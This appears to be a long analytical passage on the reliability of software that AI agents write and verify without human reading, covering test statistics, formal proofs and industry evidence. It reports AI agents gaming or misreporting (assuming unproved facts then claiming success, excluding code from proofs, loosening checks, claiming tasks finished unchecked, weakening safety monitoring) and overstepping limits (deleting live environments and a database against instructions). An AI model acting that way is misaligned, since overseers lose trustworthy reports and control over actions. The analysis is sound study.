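People can uncover this kind of omission by checking random samples. To calculate the error rates, the team has to sample both accepted and rejected changes. Suppose people check 100 of the 861 accepted changes in the earlier table and 100 of the 139 rejected ones, and find 9 wrong changes in the accepted sample and 65 in the rejected sample. Scaled up to all 1,000 changes, that is about 77 wrong changes accepted and 90 rejected, so the false acceptance rate is 77 ÷ 167, or about 46%. If the team sampled only accepted changes, it would learn that about 9% of them were wrong, but not what share of all wrong changes the verifier caught.

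Even checking 100 changes gives only a rough estimate, since finding 9 wrong ones is consistent with a true share of about 4% to 16%. Reviewers also need much more time than an ordinary review allows, and should run the changes as well as read them, because any fault they miss makes the verifier seem more accurate than it is.

Rechecking only the cases where the verifier disagrees with the answer key inflates the verifier's measured accuracy, because every correction to the key raises its score and the cases where both are wrong are never checked. Shen and colleagues avoided this by rechecking all 90 labels. Farrag mainly rechecked programs that reviewers had rejected, so some faulty programs that all the reviewers accepted may still count as correct.

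An audit should also confirm that the verifier examined the submitted code. Farrag let OpenAI's Codex agent review 300 programs with permission to run them. It ran commands in 171 of its reviews, but in 168 of those it first replaced the program with its own corrected version and tested only that. A record showing that the agent had "run the code" would therefore have been misleading. The agent accepted none of the buggy programs, but it rejected 18% of the correct ones.

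## Whether guarantees hold beyond the tested cases

Even a verifier that never makes a mistake can judge only the cases it receives, and customers will use the software in ways nobody tried. A team that releases the folder-sharing feature unread could be relying on any of these claims:

- The feature passed 3,000 test scenarios.
- It will fail in fewer than one in 1,000 uses, provided that customers use it much as the scenarios do.
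- It can never show a contractor a file from outside the shared folder, whatever the contractor sends it.

Passing tests show that the software worked in the cases tested. Estimating a failure rate from those results requires statistics and several assumptions. Showing that the software handles every possible request correctly requires a mathematical proof, because there are too many requests to test them all. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) calls test results "exists" claims and proof results "forall" claims.

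### What 3,000 passes are worth

Let p be the chance that the feature fails in a single use. The chance that n independent uses all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

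p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Under the statistical rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after 3,000 passes and no failures is 0.1%. If the true rate were any higher, a perfect run of 3,000 would happen less than one time in 20. The true rate may be zero, but it may also be 0.1%, or 1,000 failures per million uses.

Dividing the bound by ten takes ten times as many passes, so a team needs about 3 million passes to lower it to one failure in a million. A single failure among the 3,000 runs would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

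### When the true rate is above the bound

The calculation assumes that the scenarios are like real use. Suppose that 2% of the folders customers share contain a confidential subfolder, and that no scenario includes one. The feature could expose the subfolder every time and still pass all 3,000 runs. If the scenarios leave out a share u of real use, the bound becomes

u + (1 − u) × 3 ÷ n

More runs shrink only the second part. With u at 2%, even 3 million passes leave the bound slightly above 2%.

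The runs also have to be independent. A team might reach 3,000 runs by testing 30 scenarios 100 times each. Ordinary software usually does the same thing every time, so the repeats add almost nothing, and the bound on the failure rate is about 10% instead of 0.1%. Repeats are more useful for software that contains a language model, like StrongDM's, because they can reveal scenarios that fail occasionally. But they are still poor evidence about scenarios the team hasn't tested.

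Random errors by the judge have a limited effect on the bound. In the Django experiment by Shen and colleagues, the best reviewer accepted 45% of wrong patches. If a judge missed a random 45% of failed runs, the bound would rise from 0.1% to about 0.18%, or 3 ÷ (3,000 × 0.55). The effect is much worse if the judge always misses the same kind of failure. For example, a judge that approves whenever the contractor gets the requested file will never report the most important fault, which is giving the contractor a file they should not have.

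Finally, agents may have tuned the software to the scenarios. Suppose 30 of the 3,000 fail at first, and the agents make changes until every scenario passes. The true failure rate may now be close to zero if they fixed the underlying causes, or still close to 1% if they only patched those 30 cases. The final score is perfect either way. Hiding the scenarios doesn't fully solve this, because the agents learn something about them from each failure report.

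Choosing among many versions causes the same problem, even without tuning. A version that fails in 0.1% of uses has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 scenarios. With 20 such versions, each with different faults, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

The remedy is to base the release decision on new scenarios that are used only once. Willison writes that StrongDM's agents ran the scenarios constantly while building the software, and he mentions no separate set for release. Agents can easily write new scenarios, but a model that missed confidential subfolders the first time may well miss them again.

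A bound also applies only to the version that passed the tests. The two-person team that merged 931 changes in November produced a new version about every 46 minutes, averaged around the clock. Most small changes leave most behavior the same, but a team that applies an earlier version's bound to a new version is assuming this without testing it.

### Scenarios that run against replicas

A perfect score in tests against service replicas like StrongDM's puts an upper bound on how often the software fails with those replicas. How often it fails with the real services also depends on how closely the replicas match them.

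Suppose the real messaging service keeps a contractor logged in on a phone for an hour after the company closes the account, and the documentation doesn't mention this. A replica built from the documentation logs the contractor out at once. Every scenario about closed accounts passes, and running more of them won't expose the mistake, because every run uses the same replica. StrongDM describes its replicas as "in-memory", so they can respond almost instantly unless somebody adds realistic network delays. A replica also becomes outdated if the real service changes after the agents copy it.

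Replicas partly make up for this by letting a team rehearse outages and other failures, so the scenarios can cover more of what happens in real use. The team then needs to know how often the replica behaves differently from the system it copies.

A team can check whether two versions of a program behave the same way by sending both the same requests and comparing the replies. Runtime Verification, a company that checks software mathematically, made a similar comparison after rewriting some operating-system code from C in Rust. It ran both versions on the same tool-generated inputs, and after one repair they agreed in all 54,019 runs. By the rule of three, we can be about 95% confident that they differ on fewer than about one in 18,000 inputs of the kind the tool generated.

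The exercise also showed how easily a test setup can misrepresent the original. The company had compiled the C code without an option that the operating system uses, which changed how the code handled very large numbers. A storage company could learn something useful from far fewer comparisons. Three hundred matching replies from a live service would put the bound on the mismatch rate at 1%, and a few new comparisons every day would help the company notice when the service changes.

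### Why testing cannot show extreme reliability

Some software has to be much more reliable than any of these tests could show. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered systems such as aircraft controls, where engineers may require a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours between failures. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, calculated how long it would take to observe just one:

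| Copies running at once | Expected time to one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

One failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

Repairing bugs as they are found does not make the required testing practical, because the remaining bugs get rarer and take longer to find. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to measure how quickly a program improved with each repair, then extended the trend. The program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on fewer than 0.1% after its sixth. If the trend continued, it would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

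Another reply is to have several teams write the program separately and combine the versions' outputs by vote. If the versions fail independently, the calculated reliability is extremely high. Butler and Finelli objected that nobody can confirm such independence by experiment at that level of reliability. The idea has revived because AI agents can write extra versions at very little cost. This makes it easy to measure how often versions fail together on ordinary inputs, but observing extremely rare failures would still take centuries of testing.

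Testing is more promising when the software receives inputs slowly and a computer can test it quickly. Butler and Finelli put the expected test time at 1.3 years for a system that gets one input a day, if each test takes a tenth of a second. A storage company is in a fairly good position. If it ran 5,000 different scenarios an hour for 30 days without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about one in 1.2 million. With 10 million shared folders a month, that still allows about eight failures a month. This bound holds only if the scenarios are realistic, the judge is right, and nobody changes the software for a month.

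Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

### How a proof covers every input

Formal verification can support a claim about every permitted input without testing each one. For example, a computer can test a sorting function on all of the roughly 3.6 million orderings of ten different items, but twenty items have more than 2 × 10¹⁸ orderings, which is too many to test in practice.

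Insertion sort takes the items one at a time and puts each in its place in a new list. The new list starts empty, so it is in order. Each insertion adds exactly one item and keeps the list in order. Together, these two facts show that the finished list is in order, whatever its length. In a formal proof, the proof checker confirms that every step follows from the earlier ones by the rules of logic.

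The result is only as good as the specification. Someone might define sorting by requiring that the output be in order, and a program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement perfectly. Stricter specifications still leave loopholes:

| Specification | Useless program that meets it |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | Return an empty list |
| The output is in order and as long as the input | Return that many zeros |
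| The output is in order and contains the same values as the input | Sort the list but drop the duplicates |
| The output is in order and contains each value exactly as often as the input | None |

The last version is what people normally mean by sorting, but even that doesn't limit how long the program may take. It also allows two files with the same date to swap places every time the page reloads.

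The storage company has the same problem, because a program that never shows anyone a file satisfies the guarantee "No request by the contractor returns a file from anywhere else". The specification must also include the guarantee that the contractor can open every file in the shared folder, which is one reason a person should approve the whole list of guarantees.

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that AI agents should prove their code correct instead of having people review it. Writing proofs suits language models because the checker rejects a wrong proof and the agent can try again. On this view, much AI output can safely go unread. People still have to read whatever the checker can't judge.

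### What a proof leaves to trust

| What people have to trust | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The specification | The code does exactly what it specifies, and that is the wrong thing |
| The assumptions | They are false in practice, for example because the login service identifies the wrong person |
| The proof checker | It accepts an invalid proof |
| The compiler | It makes a mistake when it turns the proved code into machine instructions |
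| The hardware | The chip doesn't behave as its description says |

This list can be much shorter than the proof. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., November 2026) reports that agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of the Signal messaging protocol's standard code. One such property is that an attacker who steals today's keys can't use them to read earlier messages. The proofs run to 6.5 million lines, but they rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the chip's behavior. At 200 lines an hour, a person could read those in about 130 hours, compared with 32,500 hours for the proofs. A person guided the agent that wrote the specifications.

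The DeepMind agents proved facts about the compiled program instead of the source code, so a compiler error can't undermine the result, but someone has to describe precisely how the chip works. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, lists assumptions behind a proof of this kind for x86, the type of chip in many PCs and servers, including one specific model of processor, an operating system that doesn't refuse certain requests for memory, and no interference from outside the program. The proved statement would also still hold if the program crashed during startup.

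Checkers are small, and people examine them closely, but what a programmer sees on the screen also depends on code outside the checker's core. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a bug in Lean, a popular system for writing proofs, that made a nonsensical proof of this famously difficult theorem appear with the check marks of a valid one. The fault was in a function that extracts pieces of text, not in the core. The Ethereum Foundation warns that the part of Lean that translates a person's statement for the core could mistranslate it, and the core would then correctly check a proof of something else.

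### Bugs in verified software

*lean-zip* is a file-compression program that ten agents wrote and verified in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data shorter than a gigabyte gives back the original. Taken alone, that theorem would also be true of a program that left the data unchanged.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break a program verified in Lean. The programmer removed the theorems and documentation so that a Claude agent wouldn't know the code was verified, then told the agent to look for faults. The agent used fuzzing tools, which feed a program huge numbers of strange inputs. After more than 105 million runs, it had found no memory errors in the program's own Lean code.

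It did find two bugs that the proofs didn't cover. One was in the code that opens ZIP archives, which had no theorems. A 156-byte file with a listed content size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The other was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. The runtime could set aside about 23 bytes and then let the program write far more into that space. All proofs about running Lean programs depend on the assumption that this code works.

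The same post cites a 2011 study of CompCert, a verified compiler, that found no bugs in its verified optimization stages but some in an unverified part. This is good evidence that proofs work where people apply them, and that the remaining bugs are mostly in the parts the proofs don't cover. Keles adds that even CompCert and seL4, a verified operating system kernel, had bugs after extensive review by other experts. He wants people to name the specific properties that were proved instead of calling software "formally verified". That seems especially wise now that agents can produce proofs much faster than experts can judge whether the theorems are worth proving.

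### Anthropic and Theorem's 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 22, 2026) reported a project with the verification company Theorem to prove properties of existing software. Claude worked on 123 open-source libraries, all of them in OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source projects.

Each library in OSS-Fuzz comes with small test programs that pass arbitrary data to it. Ordinary fuzzing runs such a program on many inputs and waits for a crash. There are about 10²⁴ possible ten-byte inputs, so a fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of them. Anthropic and Theorem turned each test into a statement about all its inputs, and Claude wrote a proof, which the proof system Rocq checked.

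EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out what they proved. For 239 of these test programs, any input smaller than 64 megabytes leads to a normal exit, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs describe the compiled program running with:

- a single thread, meaning that it does one thing at a time;
- all the library code it needs built into one file;
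- a fixed amount of memory;
- a mathematical model of the Linux operating system and a RISC-V chip.

The proofs don't show that the libraries are free of other bugs. A program might call a library in ways none of the test programs do. The setting is also unusual. Anthropic acknowledges, in a passage Leip quotes, that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM" and load shared library code while the program runs. The same source code may well be safe under those conditions, but the proofs don't cover them. Claude also patched some libraries first, so those proofs apply to the patched versions. It couldn't prove every target it attempted.

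Finding bugs may have been as valuable as producing the proofs. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including one in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, that let data overflow its allotted memory. A failed proof attempt often reveals the input that breaks the program. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, think AI-written proofs are excellent for finding bugs, but note that finding bugs doesn't establish whether the code is correct.

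Software can also be free of crashes and still behave wrongly. When a contractor opens "Salaries" without permission, the software finds the file, sends it and exits normally. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such faults logic bugs, in which software breaks an unstated rule about how it should behave, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automatic tools detect. The 239 proofs rule out a large and dangerous class of security holes, but that class does not include this fault.

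In a smaller part of the project, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the programming language Python and proved that it followed a formal description of the language. The proof did not cover whether the description matched real Python, so the researchers tested that. OpenNET reports that they ran more than 1.7 million random programs in both and got the same result 99.95% of the time. The roughly 850 differences were known edge cases.

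### Security software in Ada/SPARK

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, July 2026) gives more detail about what proofs miss. It describes how agents at the German company secunet wrote encryption and secure-communication software in SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada designed for verification. The tool GNATprove breaks each claim about the code into small statements, called proof obligations, and tries to prove them. It proved all 49,280 obligations, covering about 78,000 lines of code. A supervisor chose among the agents' proposals and reviewed their work but wrote no code or proofs.

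Most of the obligations concerned errors such as numeric overflow or reads outside a list. For a few components, including some standard encryption methods, GNATprove also confirmed that the code computes the right result. It did not confirm this for any of the encryption schemes designed to resist quantum computers or any of the communication protocols.

Philipp estimates that the agents reduced the human time needed by a factor of 20 to 40, based on a single component, an encryption scheme called FrodoKEM. Comparable work had taken a junior developer about six weeks, or 240 hours, while supervising the agents took about six hours, a factor of 40. Including the time spent on review and on preparing the agents' instructions lowers the factor to about 20. Philipp calls the comparison illustrative only. A senior developer might have been faster, and the figure excludes computing time. But even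 a fivefold saving would make proofs practical for much more software.

Several defects survived all the proofs:

| Defect | What found it |
|---|---|
| FrodoKEM packed two bits into each number, which is right for its smallest version but wrong for the larger ones | Published test vectors, which are inputs with known correct outputs, for the larger versions |
| A program for secure remote login combined the ingredients of its encryption keys in the wrong order | A trial with OpenSSH, an independent program for the same job |
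| An agent told GNATprove to assume facts it couldn't prove, then reported success | Human review |

The agent's login program completed the opening exchange with OpenSSH but failed at the first encrypted message. If both ends had run the agent's program, they would have made the same mistake and the connection would have worked. Testing against a replica of OpenSSH would also have missed the fault if the agent that built the replica had made the same misreading.

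Once agents were forbidden to assume convenient facts, they began to exclude code from the proof instead. Philipp couldn't ban all exclusions, because some code, such as the part that connects to the network, has to stay outside the proof. A team could have software list every exclusion for a person to approve, much as it could require human approval for changes to a review policy.

Philipp also lists human review of specifications among the checks that dealt with defects the proofs couldn't detect. He thinks the main job left for people is comparing the specification with the published standard. Encryption is unusually well suited to this because it has detailed public standards, official test vectors and independent programs to test against. A company that invents a way to share folders with contractors has none of these, so mistakes in its specification are harder to find.

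### What is worth proving

Keles compares software to a car. Engineers can define precisely what an engine or a database must do, but no formula defines a comfortable seat or a pleasant screen. Philipp likewise found that no proof obligation could express whether the secunet messaging program's interface was smooth or looked good.

For the storage company, the access rules are the best candidate for proof. A fault would do serious damage, the code that makes the final decision can be small, and the requirement fits in a sentence or two. A proof could rule out every sequence of searches, exports and saved links that leads a contractor to a file outside the shared folder. It would depend on the login service identifying people correctly, which the company could check with tests against the real service.

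Even a valid proof will let contractors read "Salaries" if the specification counts subfolders as part of the shared folder.

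## What companies and AI laboratories have experienced

Real projects can show things that experiments can't, such as what happens to a codebase after months of agent-written changes. But their records rarely show whether anyone read those changes, so most of this evidence is about coding with AI in general and is little help in judging the effects of dropping human review.

### 806 projects that adopted Cursor

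The most careful study of maintainability, *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. The researchers dated each adoption by the first Cursor settings file in the project's history.

The method, called difference-in-differences, removes changes that would probably have happened anyway. Suppose warnings from an automatic code checker rise 50% in the projects that adopted Cursor and 15% in the others (the numbers are invented). The estimated effect is

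1.50 ÷ 1.15 − 1 ≈ 30%

The actual estimates, averaged over the months after adoption, were:

| Measure | Change | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +2.6% | No |
| Lines of code added | +28.6% | Yes |
| Warnings from the code checker | +30.3% | Yes |
| Complexity, a measure of how hard code is to follow | +41.6% | Yes |
| Share of lines that are duplicates | +7.0% | No |

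The averages do not show that the increase in output was brief. Projects added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but the gain had disappeared after two months, while warnings and complexity stayed high. The paper's discussion section gives the rise in complexity as about 25%, which conflicts with its results table, so the finding that complexity rose is more reliable than the estimate of how much.

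More complex code slowed later work, but not by enough to explain why the burst of output ended. By the paper's estimates, a 42% rise in complexity would cut the lines added in the following month by about 22% (1.42 to the power −0.718 is 0.78). The researchers think many developers also got frustrated and stopped using Cursor. Output did stay higher in the months when developers were still editing their Cursor settings.

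Much of the increase in warnings and complexity came from the amount of code. Among projects of similar size and pace, those using Cursor had no more warnings than the others, but their code was still about 9% more complex. A careful reviewer might have prevented this remaining difference by asking for a simpler version.

The study didn't measure review, so it can't show whether a reviewer would have done so. The median project had three contributors, and at least a quarter had no more than one, so many of these projects probably had nobody to review changes even before they adopted Cursor. The projects adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since then.

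### Less reuse and more copying

More recently, GitClear, which sells code analytics, and GitKraken, which sells tools for developers, analyzed 623 million code changes made between 2023 and 2026. According to LeadDev, AI had helped with a quarter of the commits, and eight measures related to maintainability had worsened. Code reuse was well below its level before AI, and LeadDev reports that duplication rose 81%. GitClear's chief executive, Bill Harding, said, "Every time you want something, AI creates a new package for it."

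This fits an older trend. GitClear's *Atlas of Developer Analytics* summarizes an earlier study in which moved or reorganized code fell from 25% of changes in 2021 to less than 10% in 2025, while copied code rose from 8% to 18%. When developers move code, they are often tidying it so that several features can share it.

He and colleagues found no significant rise in duplication, but they measured it across the whole codebase, where old code dilutes any change in new code. For example, if a project has 100,000 lines, 5% of them duplicates, and adds 10,000 lines of which 8% are copies, overall duplication becomes 5.3%. If 18% of the new lines are copies, it becomes 6.2%, which is less than a percentage point higher even though the rate of copying in new code has more than doubled.

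The GitClear comparisons have no control group. Companies also changed their staffing, programming languages and products between 2021 and 2026, and any of these changes could affect how much code they copy.

In another study, GitClear reported in January 2026 that heavy AI users produced 4 to 10 times as much durable code as non-users, but also 9 times as much churn, meaning code that is soon rewritten or deleted. How the two groups compare depends heavily on the measure. Relative to the code that lasted, heavy users' churn could have been anywhere from slightly lower than non-users' (9 ÷ 10) to more than twice as high (9 ÷ 4). GitClear notes that the productivity figure partly reflects which developers use AI most.

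People can catch duplication by reading, but a program can also search for it, so these figures are a better argument for running such a program on every change than for having a person read each one.

### Delivery stability

The best-known data on whether software releases break things comes from DORA, a Google research program that surveys people who work in technology. *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025) describes a survey of nearly 5,000 people, 90% of whom used AI at work. Greater use of AI was associated with less stable delivery, as it had been the year before. It was also associated with faster delivery, which had not been the case the year before.

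Google's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (April 2026) draws on the same survey. Of the ten outcomes DORA studied, instability had the second-strongest link with AI use, after individual effectiveness. People who used AI more also reported better code quality. Both findings can be true if each change is slightly better but there are many more changes, or if the problems appear only when changes reach customers.

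Google's report includes an example of what instability might cost. The company in the example goes from 50 releases a year to 56, and the share that cause trouble rises from 5% to 6%. Each failure lasts four hours and costs $100,000 an hour. The yearly cost is

50 × 0.05 × 4 × $100,000 = $1,000,000 before

56 × 0.06 × 4 × $100,000 = $1,344,000 after

If a company makes only 12% more releases but the share that fail rises from 5% to 6%, the number of failures rises by about a third. These inputs are assumptions for a calculator, and DORA did not measure a rise from 5% to 6%.

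The survey results are self-reported. According to the report, as quoted by RedMonk (2025), if two similar people work in similar conditions, the one who uses more AI "will report" more instability. Perhaps teams whose releases are already chaotic turn to AI in the hope of catching up. Google, which sells AI coding tools, expects the instability to be temporary while companies adapt, but so far it has lasted through two annual surveys.

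DORA's result is also hard to use as evidence for or against human review, because it compares people by how much AI they use and doesn't separate teams that read their code from teams that don't. Google suggests that AI produces more code than release systems and "manual review gates" can handle. If so, many of the unstable teams had human reviewers who didn't prevent the instability, possibly because they had too little time to read the code properly.

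### Signs that teams are adapting

The newest data is more encouraging. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) reports on more than 22 million automatic build-and-test runs from August 2026. Confident Commit is the newsletter of CircleCI, which sells the service that runs them. At the start of the year, AI-written code was causing oversized changes and broken builds. By August, the success rate of runs on main code had recovered from a five-year low, and developers were fixing broken main code sooner, even though teams were running more checks each time.

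A higher success rate means only that more code passed the team's checks, and it would also rise if agents loosened those checks, as they did at Socket. Most teams weren't shipping faster. Activity on unfinished features had grown by 40% since the first quarter, and the newsletter attributes the delay to reviewing, validating and combining the changes. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* describes a similar pattern earlier, in which developers completed 21% more tasks while their organizations' delivery figures stayed flat.

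Code changes are also getting bigger. The average pull request has grown from 42 to 72 lines, according to *AI in engineering Q2 2026 benchmarks research readout* (2026) from DX, a company that sells measurements of developers' work. DX warns that people are more likely to rubber-stamp large changes, and that these are harder to reverse.

Spotify has responded to a rise in code changes by improving its ability to find and undo the bad ones. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports changes to the company's testing, monitoring, automated maintenance and capacity to withdraw releases. If 1% of changes need withdrawing, a company that goes from 10,000 changes a month to 20,000 has to withdraw 200 a month instead of 100, even if its code is as good as before.

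### Agents that stop without checking

A verifier can't catch errors if nobody runs it. In *Soei*, Khan and Kumar K S (2026) studied how often coding agents finish without checking their last edit. They divided records of 45 real working sessions, from between April and October 2026, into episodes that each run from one human message to the next. Agents edited code in 893 of these episodes.

Software first labeled an episode "unverified" if no check succeeded after the last edit. Running the changed program, opening the page in a browser and building the project all counted as checks, as did ordinary tests. The first version of this software labeled 42.1% of the episodes unverified, but it was missing many real checks. The final version labeled 25.1%. Khan then inspected samples of 30 episodes and found that 83.3% of the "unverified" labels and 96.7% of the "verified" labels were right. The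 corrected estimate is

0.251 × 0.833 + 0.749 × 0.033 ≈ 23.4%

with a 95% confidence interval from 17.1% to 35.7%. So in roughly one episode in four, the agent handed back code that it hadn't checked since changing it. Agents also marked 322 items on their to-do lists as completed after editing code, and for 186 of them (57.8%) no check had run between the edit and the claim.

When the agents did check, they mostly just ran the program, which reveals little about unusual cases. Only 4.5% of their checks were formal tests.

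All 45 sessions come from Khan's computer at Intel, and Khan also inspected them, so the rate could be quite different elsewhere. A person was also present during the sessions and may have checked the code before sending the next message. An agent may test its work less when a person is likely to review it.

Missing checks are also one of the easiest faults to fix without a human reader, because continuous integration normally blocks any change that hasn't passed its tests since the last edit. The finding is a good reason not to accept an agent's claim that it has finished, but it doesn't show that a person has to read the code.

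### What the laboratories do

The companies that make the agents have more experience with them than anyone else. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, and Anthropic has reported a tenfold increase in merges. If the number of reviewers and the size of the changes stayed the same, a reviewer who used to spend 30 minutes on each change would now have three minutes.

On Anthropic's Claude Code team, some changes need no human approver, while sensitive ones, such as changes to billing, always need one. This shows where people who know the agents well still want a colleague's approval. Judging whether they chose the right changes to exempt would require knowing how often those changes turned out to be faulty. Anthropic sells both the agents and a system for approving their changes, so its practice is partly advertising for its products.

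OpenAI requires a formal review at a later stage, before a model moves from research to use by its own staff and again before release, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026. The review covers the model and the evidence that it is safe, so it is closer to Sion and April's approval of evidence than to code review. A model could pass without anyone having read its training code, and even a careful reading of all that code would not ensure that the model was safe to release.

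OpenAI also reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened its safety monitoring.

### Outages and what companies changed afterward

In the best-known incidents, agents acted directly on live systems. Well-documented outages caused by agent-written code that nobody read are hard to find.

Amazon's cloud business had a 13-hour service interruption in December 2025. According to the *Financial Times*, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a live system, and it deleted and recreated the environment it was working in. Amazon blamed user error, saying that someone had set the access permissions too broadly, and said that the incident affected one cost-reporting service in one region. It nevertheless began requiring a second person's review for access to live systems.

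After an incident in which an agent deleted an environment, Amazon added human sign-off for permission to act on a live system. Reviewing the agent's code beforehand might not have helped, because the harm came from an action the agent took rather than from faulty code in a pull request. Amazon's explanation is plausible as far as it goes, since a person with the same permissions could have deleted the same environment, but the agent's role is still relevant because a person might have hesitated.

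In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database after the customer had told it not to change anything. Replit responded by automatically separating the databases that agents use during development from live ones, rather than adding a reviewer. For this kind of accident, separation is probably better than review because it works at any hour and doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

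Both incidents are quite different from the "Salaries" folder, because people notice a deleted database within minutes but may not notice an overly permissive access rule for months. The incidents that become public are therefore likely to be the sudden ones, which are little help in estimating how many unnoticed faults unread code contains.

### Documented successes

Some unattended projects have done well by their own measures. StrongDM's three engineers built working security software. Roy's Kitchen Loop, which didn't require anyone to read code, merged more than 1,094 pull requests, and its automatic check detected no regressions. If the merges were independent and the check always caught what it was designed to catch, then by the rule of three, at most about 0.3% of such merges (3 ÷ 1,094) would cause a regression that the check can detect.

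The healthcare platform that Ferris and Bonilla studied is in some ways more informative, because outsiders looked at the records and reported failures as well as successes. A practice relied on it for real work, despite faults in the platform's backup checks and monitoring.

These cases show that software nobody has read can work. They don't show that it works as well as software people have read, because none of them had a comparison project. They also cover only months, and in He and colleagues' study the added complexity lasted longer than the gain in speed.

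### Why the record is so thin

Counting published successes and failures gives a poor estimate of how often unattended development works, because companies choose what to publish. Vendors of software factories benefit from describing ones that work, while a company whose unread code leaked customer files has reason to say no more about the leak than the law requires. Journalists partly correct for this, but they prefer dramatic failures, and a company that has stopped reading its code without any trouble may never mention it.

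Faults made by agents and people also look alike. People were leaving out permission checks long before coding agents existed. An incident report may identify the missing check without recording whether a person or an agent wrote the code, or whether the person who approved the change had read it.

Even a report that traces outages to AI-written code doesn't show that AI code is less reliable than human code. DX says that AI writes more than half of merged code. If the share were 55% and AI code were exactly as reliable as human code, about 55% of coding faults would still be in AI-written code. A company could therefore learn that AI wrote the code behind most of its outages and still not know whether to change its rules.

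Companies lack control groups because they usually change several things at once. A team that stops reviewing may also start using a newer model, write better tests and release more often. It will also tend to stop reviewing its safest code first. If unread changes then cause fewer incidents than reviewed ones, that may only be because they affect less dangerous code, such as help pages rather than access rules.

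A large company could run a trial to measure how much human review reduces faults. It would select changes it is willing to release unread, randomly assign some of them to be read by a person, and count the faults that appear in each group over the next few months. If 1% of the read changes and 1.5% of the unread ones caused a fault, the company would need about 7,700 changes in each group, or 15,400 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The two-person team that merged 931 changes in November would take almost 17 months to produce that many. A company with 20,000 changes a month could produce them in under a month, but would then have to wait for faults to appear.

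The trial would be less useful for the most dangerous changes, such as changes to access rules, because no sensible company would release a random selection of them without review. A company could still test its reviewers by having two people read each of these changes separately before release and comparing the faults they find.
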